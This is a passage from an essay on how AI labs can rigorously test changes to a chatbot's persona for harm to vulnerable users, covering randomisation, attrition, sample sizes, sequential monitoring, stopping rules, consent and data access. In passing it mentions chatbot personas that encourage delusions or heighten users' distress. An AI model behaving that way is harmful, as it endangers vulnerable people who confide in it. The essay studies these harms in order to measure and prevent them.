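The best way to find out what would have happened without the change is to assign the new persona at random. The lab should randomise by person, not by conversation, because someone who talks to a kind chatbot on Monday and a brisk one on Tuesday is reacting to both. It might give the new version to 1% of users, then 5%, then 25%, then everyone except a holdout group, who keep the old version for several months.

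A staged release limits the damage if the new version is worse, but the early stages give only rough estimates. In the test of the assistant that could hand users to staff, more people seemed to solve their problems unaided when 5% of users had the new version, but the gain was smaller when more people had it. A one-week stage will also miss delusions that take months to develop.

OpenAI has said it will sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" phase before a release. This is a good way to find faults early, but the volunteers' opinions can't replace random assignment, because people who choose to try a new chatbot are probably unlike those who will be upset to lose the old one.

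The lab must then compare everyone originally assigned to the new persona with everyone originally assigned to the old one, including people who have left. Suppose each group contains 1,000 vulnerable users, and 50 of those with the old persona have a crisis. In the new persona's group, 100 people dislike it and leave, and 20 of them have a crisis, as do 36 of the 900 who stay. The new persona has raised the crisis rate from 5% to 5.6%, but it seems to have reduced the rate to 4% if the lab looks only at those who stayed.

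That calculation depends on knowing what happened to the people who left, and long studies lose many participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached only 439 of them again about a year later. Of those, 108 had stopped using chatbots. The study kept them in its main analysis, recording their use as zero, and got consistent results when it left them out. It also corrected statistically for the kinds of people who tend not to return. These steps were sensible, but no correction can fully make up for 743 missing people if many of them left for reasons the first survey didn't record.

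Akbulut and colleagues excluded anyone who missed one of their five daily sessions. This may have mattered little in a short, paid study of personalisation, but in a test of a persona change, the same rule could exclude people who left because of the change. A lab would do better to choose a few hundred people at random from those who left and pay them to answer questions. Answers from 400 of 500 people chosen this way would be more informative than answers from 5,000 volunteers out of 50,000.

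The lab should also run the test long enough for the novelty to wear off. In the British trial, people's preference for a warm chatbot shrank over four weeks, and long-time users of a chatbot may need much longer to get used to a new manner. Analysing new users separately helps isolate the effect of the personas themselves, because the difference between the two versions among existing users also includes the effect of losing a familiar persona.

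### How many users the test needs

Rare outcomes require enormous groups. For a rare event and two groups of equal size, the number of users needed in each is about:

n = 15.7 ÷ (r² × p)

Here p is the share of users who would have the event anyway, and r is the relative change the lab wants to detect, so r is 0.1 for a 10% change. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size (80% power).

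Of ChatGPT's weekly users, 0.15% show signs of possible suicidal planning. To detect a 10% change in that share, a lab would need 15.7 ÷ (0.01 × 0.0015), or about 1.05 million users in each group. One group would then have about 1,570 users with these signs, and the other 157 fewer. Chance alone would typically make the two counts differ by about 56 (the square root of 2 × 1,570), so a gap of 157 is 2.8 times that.

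| Outcome | Share affected | Change to detect | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of possible suicidal planning | 0.15% | 10% | about 1.05 million |
| A rare severe crisis | 1 in 10,000 | 20% | about 3.9 million |
| The same crisis among people at high risk | 2% (invented) | 20% | about 19,600 |
| Death by suicide within a year | 11.25 in 100,000 | 0.52% | more than 5 billion |

The last row uses the high estimate of deaths attributable to a chatbot, about 930 out of 90,000, and assumes that a new persona would prevent half of them. Even then, the trial would need more people than there are in the world. A lab will never learn from a trial whether an ordinary persona change altered the number of suicides, and it shouldn't treat a result of "no significant difference in deaths" as reassurance.

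Inaccurate flags mean the groups must be even larger. If only half of the flagged users are true cases and the number of false flags stays the same, a 10% fall in true cases appears as a 5% fall in flags, and the lab needs four times as many people. The holdout group can, however, be smaller than the group with the new persona. With 20 million users, a holdout of about 540,000 would be enough for the first row, provided everyone else had the new persona.

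Focusing on people at high risk makes a test much more practical, as the third row shows. The lab has to identify them from what it knew before assignment, because the persona may affect who shows signs of risk later. Such a test still misses people whose first crisis comes during the trial.

For an average score, the number of people needed per group is 15.7 ÷ d², where d is the difference in standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 6,300 people per group. Akbulut and colleagues planned to detect a difference of 0.30, which requires 174 by this formula. They aimed for 380 because they wanted at least 90% power and allowed for testing several outcomes.

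But much smaller losses may still affect the overall balance. In the earlier example of a change that prevents 50 deaths, the break-even loss of 53 minutes corresponds to about 0.001 standard deviations for a year. Measuring that would take 15.7 million people in each group, and the chatbot has only 20 million users, so the lab can't prove that the average loss is below break-even. It can rule out losses that an individual would notice, and look for larger losses among people who used the old persona for support.

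### The effect of publicity

A silent test of a persona change doesn't measure the effects of announcing it. After an announcement, users read the headlines, see other people grieving and may conclude that a chatbot they confide in is dangerous. Much of the effect of the antidepressant warnings probably came from publicity, which a silent trial of new label wording would not have captured.

Keeping the holdout group after the announcement doesn't solve the problem, because its members read the same news. Suppose that in an unannounced test, the holdout group has 100 crises and an equally large group with the new persona has 90. After alarming headlines, the figures rise to 130 and 120. The new persona still seems to prevent 10 crises, but the two groups together have 60 more than before.

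The lab can test the publicity it controls. It could randomly give some users a full explanation two weeks before the change and others a short notice on the day, then compare how many in each group seek help or leave. It has to look at trends over time to estimate the effect of the headlines.

### When the lab can't randomise

When a law requires a change for everyone at once, or a fault is too dangerous to leave in place for a holdout group, the lab can use an interrupted time series, with the regression equation used for the drug warnings. This design is weaker than random assignment. *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design* (Baicker and Svoronos, 2019) shows that a series with no comparison group is much more vulnerable to other influences than researchers often admit. Stone and colleagues make the same criticism of the studies of the boxed warning.

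A comparison group helps remove influences that affect everyone. Suppose signs of crisis are 10% above projection on the changed chatbot and 8% above projection on a similar chatbot that stayed the same. The change may then explain only about 2 percentage points of the increase.

But the comparison group has to be unaffected by the change. If distressed users leave the first chatbot for the second, part of that 8% is harm the change caused, and subtracting it hides that harm. Ogino and Schmidt, for example, used adults as the comparison group in Japan, but the new antidepressant labels may have affected adults too. The two groups should also have followed similar trends before the change. Stone and colleagues object that Khan's article presented Americans aged 55 and over as a stable comparison group, when suicide rates in several of the groups it covered were 25% to 44% higher in 2021 than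 in 2001.

A common rule of thumb is to have at least eight measurements before the change and eight after it. That may take 16 years with yearly death rates, but it takes a lab with weekly data 16 weeks. A lab that expects to change a persona should therefore start measuring now, using the same definitions throughout.

### Hospital records, consent and privacy

Labs have enough users to study many rare events, but they don't know which users were later hospitalised or died. They can't tell whether the owner of an inactive account has died or bought a new phone. Linking accounts to health records would provide some of this missing information. If 0.2% of users a year were admitted to hospital for self-harm or psychosis, for instance, a lab could detect a 20% change with about 196,000 linked users in each group.

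Linking chats to medical records should require explicit consent, because chats include some of the most private things people write. The lab should ask before it assigns anyone to a persona. People who agree will differ from those who refuse, but those who agree will still be split between the two personas at random, so the comparison will be fair. If the lab asked afterwards, people harmed by the change might be more likely to refuse, which would bias the comparison.

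The lab doesn't need to see the medical records. A university or health agency could match them to a list of participants and give the lab only the totals for each group, leaving out any total so small that it could identify a person. The university or agency wouldn't need to see the conversations.

Automated analysis can reduce how many conversations people have to read. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), a study by OpenAI and MIT, used it to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. But someone still has to read conversations to validate the classifiers, so a lab should ask a random sample of users for permission and pay clinicians to read what those users agree to share.

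### Watching the results as they arrive

If severe harm is increasing, the lab shouldn't wait six months to find out. But checking repeatedly with an ordinary statistical test makes a false alarm more likely. If the lab runs a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm ten times as the data accumulate, and stops at the first significant result, the total risk rises to about 19%. Sequential monitoring requires stronger evidence at each check, which keeps the total risk at 5% however many times the lab checks.

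In 2018, Lu and colleagues tested this approach on the antidepressant warnings. They went through old records from 11 health systems as if the data were arriving for the first time, comparing the number of events with the number they expected. For counts of rare events, the method they used (the maximised sequential probability ratio test) can calculate a score like this whenever there are more events than expected:

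score = O × ln(O ÷ E) − (O − E)

O is the observed number, E is the expected number and ln is the natural logarithm. The score measures how much better a raised rate fits the data than the expected rate does. If the lab expects 50 crises and 72 occur, the score is about 4.3, which would be a signal with an alarm limit of 4.

Lu and colleagues detected signals of more suicidal behaviour among adolescents and young adults within five to seven quarters of the warnings. They also detected signals of more suicides in both groups, although their 2014 study of 11 health plans had found no change in deaths. They cautioned that a signal doesn't show that the warnings caused the increase.

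Plöderl and Hengartner report that Stone criticised the study in the same journal for its largely arbitrary choices. Such choices can determine whether the formula triggers an alarm. If a different baseline period had led the lab to expect 55 crises instead of 50, the same 72 would give a score of only 2.4 and no alarm. Sequential monitoring controls the errors that come from checking the data often, but it can't correct a bad projection.

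In their reply, *Counter-Point* (2018), Lu and colleagues accept that sequential analysis is not causal evidence but defend it as an early warning that should lead to further investigation. This is reasonable because an early warning can be useful even if some alarms are false. A regulator that learned of a possible problem after 18 months could investigate while there was still time to act.

A lab with a random holdout group is in a much better position than Lu and colleagues were, because it doesn't have to guess how an old trend would have continued. It can take the expected number from people still using the old persona over the same period, so a news story or a difficult winter affects both the expected and observed numbers. It must allow for chance variation in the holdout group too.

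### Rules for stopping and reversing

Before the release, the lab should write down what would make it pause or reverse the change. These rules would suit the hypothetical lab with 20 million users.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A death or hospital admission that the transcript plausibly links to the new persona | Stop expanding the release until clinicians have reviewed the case |
| Severe-risk conversations pass the alarm limit in any group named in advance | Move that group to a more careful model and investigate |
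| Wellbeing falls by 0.1 standard deviations among people who used the old persona for support | Restore its harmless features and slow the transition |
| People become less likely to seek help from others, by a margin set in advance | Withdraw the new version |

The lab needs separate rules for vulnerable groups because the average outcome can improve while theirs gets worse. Suppose 200,000 of the 20 million users depend on the chatbot's old persona for support. A change reduces crises among everyone else from 990 to 891 but raises them in this group from 200 to 260. The total falls by 39, while the group's crises rise by 30%. Knowing this, the lab could keep the change for most users and give this group a gentler transition.

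A separate rule for every possible group would raise too many false alarms. With ten independent groups and a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Three or four groups would be more manageable, such as teenagers, people with earlier signs of crisis and people who use the chatbot for companionship. An alarm in one of them should trigger a quick review, and a permanent decision should wait for stronger evidence.

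The rules should also specify what the lab will go back to. The old persona may have the fault that led to the change, and a second sudden switch could upset people who had adjusted to the first. Pausing the release and routing the affected conversations to another model would often be safer.

Who applies the rules also matters. In drug trials, an independent committee often does this, and it sees the results for each group while the people running the trial don't. A lab could set up a similar committee and exclude anyone responsible for usage targets.

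### Experimenting on people at risk

A randomised test deliberately gives some people a version that may turn out to be worse, and some of those people may be suicidal. Medical ethics usually requires that researchers be uncertain which option is better. A lab that knows its old persona encourages delusions would fail that standard if it kept a holdout group on that persona. But the lab may be unsure whether a friendlier tone helps, so it can correct the known fault for everyone and randomise only the tone. The invented lab could keep routing delusional conversations to its more careful model in both groups.

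Changing the chatbot's personality for everyone without a test is no safer for users than testing the change on 1% of them first. If the new persona is worse, all 20 million users get it, and the lab may never find out that it is worse. This is a strong argument for testing, but it doesn't justify testing in secret.

Current practice on consent varies. Ash's users opted in to the use of their anonymised data for research, but they were assigned to experiments under the terms of service, which hardly anyone reads, least of all someone who opens a mental health chatbot in distress. Akbulut and colleagues set a better example. An internal ethics board reviewed their study, and after the study they told participants which version of the chatbot they had used and let them request the deletion of their data. In a two-day pilot with 119 people, the chatbot sometimes heightened the emotion of a conversation,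 and the researchers changed its instructions before the main study.

A lab can't get individual consent from every user before a small change in wording, but it could tell all users that it tests different personas, let them opt out easily, and ask for explicit consent when a test includes questionnaires or health records. Teenagers can't give full consent, but excluding them would leave the lab without test results for the group that worries people most. A reasonable compromise is to test on adults first, then include teenagers only with a parent's permission and independent ethical review, and only when both versions being compared meet the lab's safety standard.

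### Who should see the data

Because a lab is judging its own product, other people need to be able to check its work. In the antidepressant dispute, Khan was still complaining after two decades about closed FDA data, in the Cato Institute's journal. Plöderl and Hengartner put their data and code online, so anyone who doubts their changepoints can recalculate them.

A lab can give different people the access they need without putting private conversations online. Outside evaluators could read consenting users' conversations on the lab's secure computers to check that its classifiers count the right things. Regulators should receive the plan before the test and reports of severe cases during it. Academics could run their own analyses on the same computers and publish the results without the lab's approval, once someone has checked that the results don't identify anyone. The public should at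 least get the plan and the main results, including unwelcome ones.

Lawyers may advise a lab not to measure harm, since a plaintiff could use the results. If testing were voluntary, the labs that tested most thoroughly would then be at a disadvantage. Regulators could reduce that disadvantage by requiring every large lab to test for harm and report the results.

### Two published tests

No lab seems to have published a test of a persona change that meets all these standards. Meta's tests come closest in scale. Between July 2024 and April 2025, Nie and colleagues tested eight new versions of the model behind its AI characters, and each update could alter the characters' manner. They randomly assigned users to the new or the current version, typically giving each new version to 10% of traffic, and measured the results for a week. They defined their measures precisely and reported the twelfth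 version's failure as well as the successes.

The main measures of success were the breadth and depth of engagement. The most successful versions increased breadth by up to 8.8% and depth by up to 19.4%, which could mean that people enjoyed the characters more, depended on them more, or both. Neither measure shows whether people were better off, and a week is too short to tell.

Their measure of depth has another problem, because it includes only people who used the characters during the test. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in the control group talk to a character for an average of 20 minutes, and 400 of 1,000 in the test group do so for an average of 24 minutes. Depth is 20% higher in the test group, even though fewer people talk to the characters and total use is lower. Reporting breadth as well, as Nie and colleagues did, makes such a loss easier to notice, but it doesn't show who left or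 why.

MIT and OpenAI's trial of ChatGPT's voices has the opposite strengths. An ethics board approved it, and the researchers registered their plan in advance, according to OpenAI. It measured loneliness and dependence as well as usage, but it was far too small to detect severe harm. A lab could combine the two approaches by assigning millions of users at random, as Meta can, and sending the MIT questionnaires to several thousand of them.

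Even a good test may change nothing if nobody has agreed beforehand how to act on the results. Safety researchers got the idea of encouraging people to take breaks during very long sessions from the MIT and OpenAI research. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company did not adopt the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.
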